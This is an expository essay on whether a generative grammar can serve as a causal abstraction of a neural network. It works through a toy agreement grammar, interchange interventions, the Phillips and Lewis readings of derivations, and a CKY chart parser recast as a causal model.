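# Can a Competence Grammar Be a Causal Abstraction of a Neural Network?

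## Grammars, parsers and causal models

A generative grammar is an explicit system of rules that assigns structures to the sentences of a language. Linguists write such grammars to describe what speakers know, for instance that "the key near the door" forms a unit in "the key near the door sticks", and that the verb has to agree with "key", whatever noun is next to it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, with a few meaningful variables, correctly describes a complicated system. One of its main applications is to artificial neural networks, whose behaviour arises from many numerical units that mean little individually. Researchers test a proposed model by changing a part of it, changing the matching part of the network, and comparing the effects.

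Could a grammar be the simple model in such a test? A grammar specifies which structures a language has, but not how, or in what order, anyone or anything finds them. A causal model, by contrast, consists only of dependencies, in which one value fixes another. Comparing the two requires tools from linguistics and the theory of causation, which are easier to grasp with a very small example.

### A small grammar and its tree

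The following grammar covers a tiny piece of English.

```
S      →  NP[n]  VP[n]
NP[n]  →  D  N[n]
NP[n]  →  NP[n]  PP
PP     →  P  NP[m]

D      →  the            P      →  near
N[sg]  →  key, door      N[pl]  →  keys, doors
VP[sg] →  sticks         VP[pl] →  stick
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase (here always a single verb), PP for prepositional phrase, and D, N and P for determiner, noun and preposition. The arrow means "can consist of". The letters n and m each stand for singular or plural, and a letter keeps its value throughout a rule. So the first rule abbreviates two rules, one that joins a singular noun phrase to a singular verb phrase and one that does the same for plurals. In the last of the four phrase rules, m appears only once, so the number of the noun inside a prepositional phrase doesn't affect the rest of the sentence. The grammar therefore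 allows "the key near the doors sticks" and excludes "the key near the doors stick".

This is a context-free grammar, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define by four components: a set of words, a set of category symbols, a start symbol (here S), and a set of rules that each have a single category on the left and a string of words or categories on the right. For "the key near the door sticks" the rules give this tree:

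```
S
├── NP[sg]
│   ├── NP[sg]
│   │   ├── D ───── the
│   │   └── N[sg] ─ key
│   └── PP
│       ├── P ───── near
│       └── NP[sg]
│           ├── D ───── the
│           └── N[sg] ─ door
└── VP[sg] ──────── sticks
```

Linguists call the structure that a grammar assigns to a sentence its *structural description*. The labelled tree above is one, and it shows that "the key near the door" is a noun phrase, that this phrase is singular because "key" is, and that "near the door sticks" is not a phrase.

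A *derivation* is a sequence of rule applications that yields such a structure. One starts from S and keeps replacing a category by what a rule allows in its place:

```
S  ⇒  NP[sg] VP[sg]
   ⇒  NP[sg] PP VP[sg]
   ⇒  D N[sg] PP VP[sg]
   ⇒  the N[sg] PP VP[sg]
   ⇒  ...
   ⇒  the key near the door sticks
```

The tree has eleven category nodes, so a full derivation takes eleven steps. The steps can come in any order, as long as each category is in the tree before one rewrites it. One could, for example, rewrite VP[sg] as "sticks" straight after the first step, or fill in "door" before "key". There are 8,960 possible orders, and all of them give the same tree.

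A *parser* is a procedure that works in the other direction, taking a string of words and finding the structures that the grammar assigns to it. One parser for this grammar might work upwards from the words. It joins "the" and "key" into a noun phrase, does the same for "the" and "door", joins "near" to the second noun phrase, attaches the result to the first, and finally adds the verb. Another might start from S and predict what should come next. A naive parser that starts from S and always expands the leftmost category may never finish, because it can apply the rule NP[n] → NP[n] PP to the leftmost noun phrase forever. This is a defect of the parser, not of the grammar.

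Parsers must also handle ambiguity. The string "the key near the door near the doors sticks" has two trees under the toy grammar, one in which the door is near the doors and one in which the key is near the doors, and a complete parser returns both. The grammar allows both trees but doesn't specify how to compute either. Jurafsky and Martin (2019), in an earlier draft of their textbook, call context-free grammars "purely declarative" for this reason. Computing the trees requires a separate algorithm that uses the grammar.

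### Competence, performance and Marr's levels

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) gave the distinction its standard form in linguistics, separating *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the actual use of language in concrete situations, with its false starts, lapses of attention and limits of memory. A competence grammar describes the knowledge. The toy grammar, for example, allows a noun phrase with fifty prepositional phrases in a row. Any listener would lose track halfway, but that is no objection to the grammar as an account of competence. Chomsky stated that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". When linguists say that a sentence has a certain derivation, on this view they make no claim about how a person would construct it, though Chomsky did expect a reasonable model of language use to contain the grammar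 as a component.

Marr (1982) drew a similar division in his work on vision. He distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing device, using a cash register as his example. The level of *computational theory* covers what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because people expect that the order of the goods won't affect the bill and that an item bought and then returned will cost nothing. The level of *representation and algorithm* covers how the device does this, for instance by using Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The level of *hardware implementation* covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register with entirely different hardware. Marr placed Chomsky's grammar at the top level, which would put a parser at the middle one. The blog post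 *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* objects that Marr's distinction is not the same as Chomsky's, and the fit is loose, since performance in Chomsky's sense includes slips and distraction as well as the choice of a procedure. Still, both distinctions allow a description of *what* a system computes to be complete and correct without specifying an algorithm.

### Causal models and interventions

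A *causal model* consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Input variables have no parents, and the experimenter sets their values. If no variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly, running the model forward from the inputs gives every variable exactly one value.

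A simple example is a model that adds three numbers. It has inputs x, y and z, a subtotal with the mechanism x + y, and a total with the mechanism subtotal + z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the subtotal is 3 and the total is 6.

An *intervention* overrides a mechanism. A hard intervention, the simplest kind, replaces the mechanism with a constant. Fixing the subtotal at 20 changes the total on the same input to 23, and changing x or y then has no effect on the total. More complex interventions replace the mechanism with a different function, such as multiplication instead of addition, or make a variable depend on new parents.

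An *interchange intervention* fixes a variable to the value it would take on a different input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with this adding model. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Running the model on the source gives a subtotal of 4 + 5 = 9. Running it on the base with the subtotal held at 9 then gives a total of 9 + 3 = 12.

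This kind of intervention is useful when the system is a neural network that adds, because nobody knows beforehand which pattern of activity, if any, represents a subtotal of 9. One can record the activity at some location while the network processes (4, 5, 6), copy it into the same location while the network processes (1, 2, 3), and look at the output. If the output is 12, which is 9 + 3, and the output also matches the predicted sum for every other pair of inputs, the location has the causal role of the subtotal. This is stronger evidence than training a classifier to read the subtotal from the network's activity, because a classifier can find information that has no effect on what the network does, as Geiger and his co-authors show with a constructed example.

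### When one model abstracts another

The general condition compares two causal models through a pair of maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as follows:

```
τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))
```

L is the low-level model, for example a neural network with one variable for each unit, and H is the high-level model. The letter i stands for any intervention on L from a chosen set, and `L_i` is L after that intervention. Run takes a model and returns the value of every variable in it. The map τ (tau) turns a complete state of L into a complete state of H, and the map ω (omega) turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The left side of the equation is the state of H we get by intervening on L, running it, and translating the result with τ. The right side is the state we get by translating the intervention with ω,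 applying it to H, and running H. If the two sides are equal for every intervention that ω covers, H is an *exact transformation* of L.

Both maps may be partial, so some network states and interventions may have no high-level counterpart. But every high-level state, and every high-level intervention in the chosen set, must have at least one counterpart in the network.

The condition is very general, and two special cases are used most often. In a *constructive abstraction*, each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and a separate map for each group takes its joint values to values of the high-level variable. The description omits low-level variables outside these groups. The groups and maps together form an alignment, and the function from network states to high-level values is the *alignment map*.

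The paper's worked example uses a puzzle from comparative psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. A circuit for the task has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three equality gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and C compares B1 with B2 and gives the answer.

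The low-level model is a small neural network of thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and an output.

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)         h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)         h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

g1 = max(0, (h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4))
g2 = max(0, (h3 + h4) − (h1 + h2))
g3 = max(0, h1 + h2)         g4 = max(0, h3 + h4)

y  = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)
```

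The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second two. With inputs of 0 and 1 there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | h1 + h2 | h3 + h4 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

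The alignment pairs each input of the circuit with an input of the network. B1 corresponds to the group {h1, h2} and has value 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if not. B2 corresponds to {h3, h4} in the same way. C corresponds to y and has value 1 if y is zero or less. The four g units do not correspond to anything in the circuit.

Suppose an interchange intervention uses the base input (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source input (0, 0, 1, 0). Each contains one matching and one mismatched pair, so the circuit outputs 0 on both. Replacing the base value of B1 with the source value sets B1 to 1. B2 is still 1 from the base, so C switches to 1. In the network, the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) on the base and (0, 0, 1, 0) on the source. Copying the first two units from the source to the base gives (0, 0, 0, 0), from which y = 0, which counts as C = 1. The circuit and the network therefore agree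 on C = 1, which neither input produces without the intervention.

The restriction to partial maps matters even here. Suppose h1 and h2 are both forced to 1 while the second pair matches. Because the units are equal, an unrestricted map for B1 would give 1, and the circuit would output 1. But the network computes y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which counts as 0. No input can produce this state of h1 and h2, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. The abstraction holds over states that some input can produce, so the alignment map must be restricted to them.

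In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) verify the match by computer for a larger network that does the same task with three possible shapes. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base input with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources, one for each middle gate. They also describe how to derive the maps for the middle variables. The experimenter chooses the groups of units and how the inputs correspond. Each group's state on a given input then maps to the aligned variable's value on that input. If a group has the same state on two inputs for which the variable has different values, the alignment fails before the experimenter intervenes.

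### Recarving the variables

Grouping units is not always enough, because a single unit in a trained network often contributes to several things at once, and the quantity of interest may lie along a direction that runs across many units. The remedy is a *translation*, a one-to-one map from the states of a model to the states of a new set of variables. It describes the same system differently without losing information.

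*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with two hidden units that computes "and" but fails an interchange test under the obvious alignment. The network takes two inputs of 0 or 1, rotates them by 20 degrees to get the hidden units h1 and h2, adds these up, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. It is right on all four inputs. The obvious high-level model stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, and the obvious alignment matches these variables with h1 and h2. In the test, the base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of about −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. With the first variable's value taken from the source, the high-level model holds two trues and outputs "true". With h1 taken from the source, the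 network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs "false".

So the alignment fails, although the network does contain both inputs. If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly the two inputs. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum minus 1.8 is 0.08, and the network outputs "true". Every other interchange also works.

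An intervention on a rotated coordinate changes h1 and h2 together, in a way that depends on the values they would otherwise have had, so it is not the same as clamping a unit. The theory requires such interventions to combine as clampings do. Interventions on two different variables must give the same result in either order, and the later of two interventions on the same variable must override the earlier one. A translation can meet this requirement and still be much stranger than a rotation. For example, suppose a circuit for the same/different task computes whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and has no gate for the second pair. It can be translated into the three-gate circuit because the first gate's output and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matched. But setting B1 to 1 then corresponds to rewiring the original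 circuit, by fixing its first gate at 1 and replacing the four-input gate with one that compares only the third and fourth inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* combines the two operations in its account of implementation. A system implements a computation if some admissible translation of the system has that computation as a constructive abstraction. The restriction to admissible translations matters because, without any limit on the translations, almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.

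For networks that learned the same/different task from examples, a rotation was both necessary and sufficient to align the circuit with the first hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues trained feed-forward networks on the task, with random vectors as the objects, until the networks made no errors even on new vectors. They measured fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched interchange interventions after which circuit and network give the same output. Guessing would score about 0.5. In the first hidden layer, a rotation fitted by gradient descent scored 1.00. The closest unrotated alignment scored 0.73, and a search through groups of units reached 0.60 at best. The network's weights stayed frozen while the rotation was fitted, so only the way of dividing the network into parts changed. Two layers later, even the best rotation did little better than chance, presumably because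 the network had by then merged the two verdicts into one.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same examples used to fit the rotation. A further check makes them more convincing. If the directions aligned with B1 only stored the two objects for a later layer to compare, a second rotation should find the first object's identity in them. That rotation scored only 0.51. The network had stored whether the objects were the same, as the circuit does at that point.

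The high-level model in these examples is a procedure with variables one can intervene on. The variable B1 has a value on every input, which depends on A1 and A2 and affects C, and one can set it to something else and observe what follows. The framework needs such a procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard insist that a computational model must have a causal reading, and they exclude recursive functions because, in their view, these describe what is computable only in terms of inputs and outputs. The toy grammar looks more like the excluded case. The rule S → NP[n] VP[n] has no value on "the key near the door sticks", and nothing in the tree happens before anything else. Because the grammar is not a procedure, it is unclear what should be matched to the network. One could use a parser that relies on the grammar, or the steps of a derivation. One could also treat the rules as constraints on the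 network's states or as mechanisms that many computations share.

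## What a grammar claims, and why it seems the wrong kind of thing to align

Chomsky wrote that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer because he wanted to keep readers from taking "generate" as the name of a process. He used the word as logicians do. When they say that a few axioms and rules generate a set of formulas, they mean only that the rules determine which formulas are in the set. In this sense, the toy grammar generates "the key near the door sticks" with a certain tree if it assigns that tree to the sentence. Chomsky wanted the description to be neutral between speaking and listening because both draw on the same knowledge.

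A grammar is easier to misread as a description of a listener's steps when its rules have a fixed order. The toy grammar's rules can apply in thousands of different orders, and nobody would mistake any one of them for the order in which a listener works. But the transformational grammars of the 1960s first built a basic structure and then applied rules that moved or deleted parts of it, often in a prescribed order. *The role of grammars in models of language use* (Berwick and Weinberg, 1983) quotes Chomsky on this point. In 1968 he accepted that one may describe a grammar as rules that apply in a certain order to relate sound and meaning, but he denied that this describes "the successive acts of a performance model".

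Still, Chomsky held that every speaker has internalised a grammar, and that it concerns mental processes mostly inaccessible to consciousness. He therefore meant a grammar to be true of something in a speaker's head, and not just a convenient way of listing sentences, although it specifies no sequence of events there. Linguists have interpreted this combination in quite different ways.

### Three readings of a derivation

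In many theories of syntax, the question "what did the dog eat?" has a derivation in which "what" starts next to "eat", as its object, and then moves to the front. Phillips and Lewis (2013), in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, report that syntacticians are rarely eager to discuss what such a derivation implies about the mind of an English speaker, and that their answers fall into roughly three types.

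On the *literalist* reading, the derivation describes a sequence of mental operations that speakers could in principle carry out but are unlikely to in ordinary conversation. For the toy grammar, the mind would at some point hold a singular noun phrase and a singular verb phrase with no words filled in yet. This reading implies that people have a system for building structures in the grammar's order, separate from the systems they use for speaking and understanding. Phillips and Lewis regard the hypothesis as clear, but they had trouble finding clear endorsements of it.

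On the *formalist* reading, the steps are related structures, and their order is not an order in time. The full representation of "what did the dog eat?" would include one structure with "what" beside "eat", another with "what" at the front, and the relation between them. A listener might assemble this representation in some other order. The reading adds little for the toy grammar, because every line of a derivation is a cut across the finished tree, so the tree already contains them all.

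On the *extensionalist* reading, the grammar only characterises a function. A function's extension is its set of input-output pairs, which two very different procedures can share. Here the extension is the set of well-formed sentences, and a grammar is good if it separates these from everything else. Phillips and Lewis suspect that many working syntacticians are comfortable with this view, and it matches much of what they do.

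On the extensionalist reading, a grammar only has to pick out the right set of sentences. The toy grammar's sentences all consist of "the", a noun, any number of repetitions of "near the" and a noun, and finally a verb that agrees with the first noun. That description picks out the same strings as the grammar without mentioning phrases, so on this reading it is just as good. Phillips and Lewis infer that the individual rules of a grammar then have no standing as mental objects, which makes it hard to maintain that children learn them one by one. They also find it odd that some theorists who take this view praise their derivations for being efficient or economical, since an abstract function does no work that could be economical.

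Chomsky held that a fully adequate grammar must generate the right set of strings and also give each sentence a structure that indicates how speakers understand it. The one-line description does not meet the second requirement, because it cannot account for the two meanings of "the key near the door near the doors sticks".

Phillips and Lewis further divide extensionalists by motive. A *strategic* extensionalist describes the function first because this is relatively easy to do for many languages, and hopes to move on to the mechanism later. A *principled* extensionalist considers describing the function an end in itself, which would remain the linguist's task even if somebody else worked out the full mechanism. Only the strategic extensionalist has a reason to care whether a grammar is suited to the next step, such as being compared with the inside of a network.

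### Does a grammar allow more than one procedure?

According to Phillips and Lewis, whether the principled position is reasonable depends on whether speakers have more than one way of assembling the same sentence structure. They call an abstract description *implementation independent* if several lower-level systems can realise it with no change in the description, and *implementation dependent* if there is only one way of realising it at the next level down. Arithmetic is implementation independent, since 48 ÷ 8 = 6 holds for a computer, an abacus and a brain. Separating speakers' knowledge of sentence structures from their methods of building them would make sense if they had several methods, but is mainly a convenience for linguists if they have only one.

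Phillips and Lewis think there is only one. Speaking and understanding both proceed roughly from left to right, and people build structure and meaning as the words arrive. Nobody seems able to reach the same interpretation in another order. Reading a sentence backwards is difficult if not impossible, although many generative derivations run in roughly that direction. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", most people first take the baby to be the one Anna dressed. Some evidence suggests that readers recover from such mistakes by returning to the point of the error and going through the rest again in the original order.

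Phillips and Lewis therefore adopt the working hypothesis that all speakers of a language share one algorithm for building sentence structure. The algorithm must work in a consistent order, but not strictly from left to right. In Japanese, for example, where the verb comes last, a listener may have to create a position for the verb before hearing it. They concede that the evidence is not extensive, and defend their hypothesis partly because it is simpler and easier to refute than the alternative. Momma and Phillips (2018) later defended the same general view, that the grammar and the system that builds structure during comprehension are one cognitive system. One reason they give is that comprehension obeys grammatical constraints very quickly, which would be surprising if it relied on a rough substitute for the grammar.

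Neeleman and van de Koot reach the opposite conclusion from a thought experiment, which Phillips and Lewis recount. Two computers with radically different architectures both use a language so well that nobody can distinguish them from native speakers. We would want to say that both speak the language. Neeleman and van de Koot infer that they share a grammar with us, and that this grammar is independent of its implementation. Phillips and Lewis reply that the example shows more about how people use expressions like "speaks French" than about the human language faculty.

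The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. Neeleman and van de Koot (2010), in *Theoretical validity and psychological reality of the grammatical code*, also reject the idea of a stored grammar that separate systems for speaking and listening use. They hold that the grammar and the theories of performance describe one object at different levels, and that the grammar expresses constraints on the object's design that hold across specific procedures. The two camps still disagree about whether there is more than one procedure for these constraints to apply to.

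The answer may well be no for humans, but the human evidence settles much less about neural networks. In 2013 Phillips and Lewis could object that machines with a full command of a language existed only in thought experiments. Current language models are real examples, and a network trained on text may not assemble sentences as people do. If it builds the same structures by a different procedure, it has a different grammar if the grammar of English includes the human procedure, but it may have the same one if Neeleman and van de Koot are right. A single human algorithm would at least give researchers one definite causal model to try first.

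Independence can also differ from level to level. Phillips and Lewis mention an argument that the brain must encode the structure of a sentence in two ways, because the synaptic changes that support long-term memory are too slow for understanding speech as it arrives. They aren't sure that the argument works. If it does, a single procedure could build sentence structure while the brain encodes the result in more than one neural format. In causal abstraction terms, one high-level variable would then have two alignment maps.

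### The argument that grammars have no direction

All of this concerns what linguists intend a grammar to describe. There is also a short argument that a grammar could not pass a test by causal abstraction, whatever linguists intend:

1. Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models.
2. A causal model needs variables with directed mechanisms, in which some values fix others.
3. A grammar supplies a set of structures and no direction.
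4. So a grammar cannot be a causal abstraction of a network, or of anything else.

The direction in the second premise runs from a variable's parents to the variable itself, and it is easy to see that the toy grammar has nothing of the kind. Consider the shortest sentences, such as "the keys stick". Two rules require numbers to match here, NP[n] → D N[n] and S → NP[n] VP[n]:

```
number of NP  =  number of N
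number of NP  =  number of VP
```

These are equations, and they can be read from either side. To turn them into a causal model, one has to decide which value fixes which, and there are at least three sensible ways to do so. (The sign := means "takes its value from".)

```
Generation      R  := singular or plural (a free choice)
                NP := R        VP := R        N := NP

Recognition     N  := number of the noun heard
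                VP := number of the verb heard
                NP := N        S := "yes" if NP = VP, otherwise "no"

Continuation    N  := number of the noun heard
                NP := N        VP := NP
```

Generation runs from S to the words, and the choice R determines whether the singular or the plural version of the rule for S is used. Recognition runs from the words to S, so the arrow between the noun and the noun phrase points the other way. Continuation takes a subject and supplies a verb, which is closer to what a language model does when it predicts the next word.

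As long as nobody intervenes, all three conform to the grammar. Generation and continuation produce only sentences in which the numbers match, and recognition accepts only those. But suppose that each model is dealing with "the keys stick" and we fix the number of the noun phrase at singular:

| Model | Effect of the intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | N becomes singular, VP stays plural | It produces "the key stick" |
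| Recognition | N and VP stay plural, S changes to "no" | It rejects "the keys stick" |
| Continuation | N stays plural, VP becomes singular | It continues "the keys" with "sticks" |

Each row is a definite prediction that one could test on a network by changing whatever part of it encodes the subject's number. But the predictions differ, and the grammar gives no reason to prefer one, because it contains only the two equations, which are the same in all three models.

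An example from neuroscience shows what can happen when researchers skip this step in comparing a linguistic theory with hardware. Many linguists hold that syntax is autonomous, in the sense that its rules do not reduce to facts about meaning or frequency. Some brain-imaging researchers found that every area that responds to syntax also responds to words, and took this as evidence against abstract syntactic computation. Coopmans and Zaccarella (2023), in *Three conceptual clarifications about syntax and the brain*, object that the autonomy thesis describes what the language system computes, and that separate computations can share the same tissue. That seems right, but it means the thesis makes no prediction about the brain by itself, so recordings can count for or against it only given a further hypothesis that links it to the brain.

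### Where the argument holds and where it gives way

Causal abstraction is by definition a relation between two causal models, so the grammar and the network must both be described as causal models. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat implementation as a relation between two mathematical objects. On this view, even a brain must be described as a causal model before one can say precisely what it implements.

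They insist on a causal reading for every computational model, but they use the term broadly, without a sharp definition, to include Turing machines, Python programs and pseudocode. Each needs a division into variables and a suitable notion of intervention. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can have the tape's cells as its variables. An intervention then holds a cell at a chosen symbol and blocks any attempt to overwrite it. The text of a program is as static as a grammar, but programmers agree on how a machine executes that text, whereas no such convention exists for the toy grammar.

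Their exclusion of recursive functions is instructive for the same reason. As a definition, the equations 0! = 1 and n! = n × (n − 1)! only pair each number with its factorial. But someone who computes 4! from the bottom up and stores each result gets 1, 2, 6 and 24, while someone who starts with 4 and multiplies by 3, 2 and 1 in turn gets 4, 12, 24 and 24. These procedures have different intermediate values, and one could intervene on either set. The exclusion therefore shows that a bare definition has no variables to intervene on, but that one can add them by choosing a procedure.

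Whether a grammar supplies a direction depends on how it is read. On the literalist reading, a derivation is a sequence of mental operations, so it has a direction. Phillips and Lewis's structure builder has one too, and if they are right about people, human grammars are procedures. The premise that a grammar supplies no direction holds on the formalist and extensionalist readings, which fit Chomsky's own statements better. A principled extensionalist could accept the entire argument without concern, having never expected the grammar to match anything inside a speaker.

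So the conclusion is correct for a grammar taken by itself, on the readings that most linguists seem to favour. But a grammar still limits which procedures are acceptable, so the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. According to Coopmans and Zaccarella, the grammar leaves the parsing algorithm open but sets boundary conditions on it. One of their examples is that a question word cannot move out of certain phrases. English speakers can't ask "what did the dog that ate bark?" to find out what the barking dog had eaten. A model of comprehension that looks for the missing object inside "the dog that ate" is therefore inadequate. In the same way, the toy grammar rules out any parser that treats "near the door sticks" as a phrase.

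A grammar thus corresponds to the class of causal models that respect its limits, and one can ask whether any model in that class is an abstraction of a given network. The answer depends on how wide the class is. Treating a grammar as a class of models is also a natural way to make Neeleman and van de Koot's position precise.

### The grammar as a single mechanism

The widest class would include every causal model that gets the right answers. The simplest of these has two variables, the string of words X and the verdict Y ("grammatical" or "ungrammatical"), and the grammar is the only mechanism between them, Y := G(X). This model meets the formal requirements of a causal model because it has variables and a direction, but it is far too easy to align.

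Suppose we match X with the input units of a network, match Y with its output units, and leave everything in between without a counterpart. Only two kinds of intervention on the network then have an equivalent in the model. One can overwrite the output, in which case both systems give whatever verdict the experimenter chose, and they agree automatically. Or one can set the input to some string x, in which case the model returns G(x) and the network returns its own verdict. The entire condition for abstraction reduces to this:

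```
the network's verdict on x  =  G(x)      for every string x
```

Any network with the right behaviour passes, and it needs only an ordinary alignment to do so. *Marginalisation* removes the network's internals by deleting variables from the causal model and connecting their parents directly to their children. Once all the hidden units are deleted, only the overall function from input to output is left. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call it trivial to describe behaviour in causal terms, since two variables are always enough. They make the same complaint about LIME, a popular method that explains a network's decision by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour on similar inputs. LIME gives identical explanations for networks that behave identically, even if they work differently inside. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that, for the same reason, the narrow technical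 definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal mechanisms inside networks, excludes tests that use only input-output pairs.

The toy grammar has a vocabulary of eight words, so there are 262,144 possible strings of six words, of which it allows 16. A parser that builds trees would give the correct verdicts, and so would a device with ten states that reads the words from left to right. The device stores whether the first noun is singular or plural, and how far it has read into the repeating pattern "near the" plus noun. Two options for the noun and three positions in the pattern make six states, and the other four are for the start, the first "the", acceptance and rejection. The device gives the correct verdict on strings of any length, but it never records that "near the door" is a phrase, or what that phrase attaches to. Under the two-variable model, the parser and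 the ten-state device both count as implementing the grammar.

Berwick and Weinberg describe the grammar's function as returning a structural description for each sentence as well as a verdict, and several descriptions if the sentence is ambiguous. Requiring these structures would exclude the ten-state device, which returns no trees, but it would also exclude ordinary language models, whose outputs are probabilities for the next word. Even if a network does output trees, comparing it with the model still tests only the output. The toy grammar has only 20 sentences of up to six words, so a table that lists those sentences with their trees, and no trees for any other string, would pass on strings of up to that length.

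Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. Berwick and Weinberg use Chomsky and George Miller's example of a machine that applies the rules of a context-free grammar and keeps track of unfinished phrases on a stack, a store in which only the top item is accessible. If the stack has room for only a few items, the machine handles simple sentences correctly but fails on those with too many nested clauses, such as "the key that the man that the dog bit lost sticks". The machine contains all the rules but lacks the memory to make full use of them. Under the two-variable model, each of these failures would count against the claim that the machine implements the grammar.

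People have similar trouble with such sentences, which is why Chomsky separated *acceptability*, how natural and easy to understand a sentence is, from *grammaticalness*, which depends on the rules alone. He doubted that any practical test could provide a necessary and sufficient criterion for grammaticalness. If so, we cannot simply read even the verdict in the two-variable model off a speaker's or a network's responses. Correct behaviour is not enough to show that a system contains the grammar, and because memory is limited, a system could contain the grammar and still make errors.

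### Four ways to add what is missing

A more informative test needs variables between the string and the verdict. The grammar does not determine these by itself, so whoever runs the test has to add something to it. If the alignment fails, the fault may lie with the grammar or with the addition, and if it succeeds, the evidence supports the two together. Four additions seem promising, and they differ in what they treat as a variable.

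If we add a parser, the variables record which stretches of words form which phrases, such as whether the first five words of "the key near the door sticks" are a singular noun phrase. The values for longer stretches depend on those for shorter ones. How closely the parser's operations must mirror the grammar's rules is a separate question. The hypothesis that they mirror them closely is called type transparency.

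One can instead apply the literalist reading to a network and let the variables hold the successive lines of the derivation, so that each rule application determines the next line from the one before. This requires choosing one of the many orders of rule application that the grammar allows.

A third option is to keep the equations as they are and treat the rules as constraints that the network's representations must satisfy jointly. No part of the structure then needs to come first. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow variables to depend on one another in a circle, so causal models based on constraints may be possible.

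Finally, a rule could correspond to a mechanism rather than a variable. The rule S → NP[n] VP[n] applies in every sentence of the toy language, and a network might use one shared mechanism for agreement in all of them. An experimenter could alter that mechanism and check whether agreement changes in every sentence at once. This test is close to a criterion the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed for distinguishing knowledge of a rule from knowledge of a list of its instances.

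## Aligning a parser that uses the grammar

A causal test needs intermediate results that depend on one another, which a parser supplies and a grammar lacks. A format that keeps the grammar's contribution separate makes it easier to see how much of the resulting model comes from the grammar. In *Principles and Implementation of Deductive Parsing*, Shieber, Schabes and Pereira (1994) developed such a format by treating parsing as logical deduction.

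### Parsing as deduction

A deductive parser proves statements about a string. Each statement, called an *item*, asserts that a certain stretch of words forms a phrase of a certain category. For "the key near the door sticks", the item [NP[sg], 1–2] asserts that words 1 to 2 form a singular noun phrase. The words themselves supply the axioms. Because the second word is "key" and the grammar contains N[sg] → key, the item [N[sg], 2] needs no further proof. All other items come from a single inference rule:

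```
[B, i–j]     [C, (j+1)–k]
-------------------------     if the grammar contains A → B C
         [A, i–k]
```

If one stretch of words forms a B, the next stretch forms a C, and an A can consist of a B and a C, then the two stretches together form an A. The goal is to prove [S, 1–6]. This is the Cocke-Younger-Kasami algorithm, or CKY, a standard bottom-up chart parser. It needs a grammar whose phrase rules all have exactly two categories on the right, as the toy grammar's rules do. For the example sentence, it proves twelve items:

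```
one word       1: D    2: N[sg]    3: P    4: D    5: N[sg]    6: VP[sg]
two words      1–2: NP[sg]         4–5: NP[sg]
three words    3–5: PP             4–6: S
five words     1–5: NP[sg]
six words      1–6: S
```

The grammar enters only through the axioms and the condition beside the inference rule. Everything else belongs to the parser. The axioms and rule don't yet specify a complete algorithm because, as Shieber and colleagues point out, inference rules determine which items a parser computes but not in what order. A control strategy determines the order. The one they use keeps a *chart* of items whose consequences the parser has already worked out and an *agenda* of items still waiting. The parser moves an item from the agenda to the chart, derives everything new that follows from it together with the rest of the chart, and puts the results on the agenda.

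Suppose the agenda starts with the six words in order. If the parser always takes the oldest item, it proves short phrases before long ones. If it always takes the newest, it starts at the right-hand end and proves that "the door sticks" is a sentence before it takes "near" or "key" off the agenda. Both strategies end with the same twelve items. The order makes little difference as long as the parser eventually derives everything that follows from the axioms and doesn't derive the same item twice.

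### The chart as a causal model

To turn the chart into a causal model, we can make every stretch of words a variable, called a cell. Six words have 21 such stretches. The value of a cell is the set of categories that its words form, which is usually empty. The grammar's word rules determine the cells for single words, and every longer cell has this mechanism:

```
cell(i–k)  :=  every category A for which
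               the grammar contains a rule A → B C,
               B is in cell(i–j), and C is in cell((j+1)–k),
               for some j between i and k − 1
```

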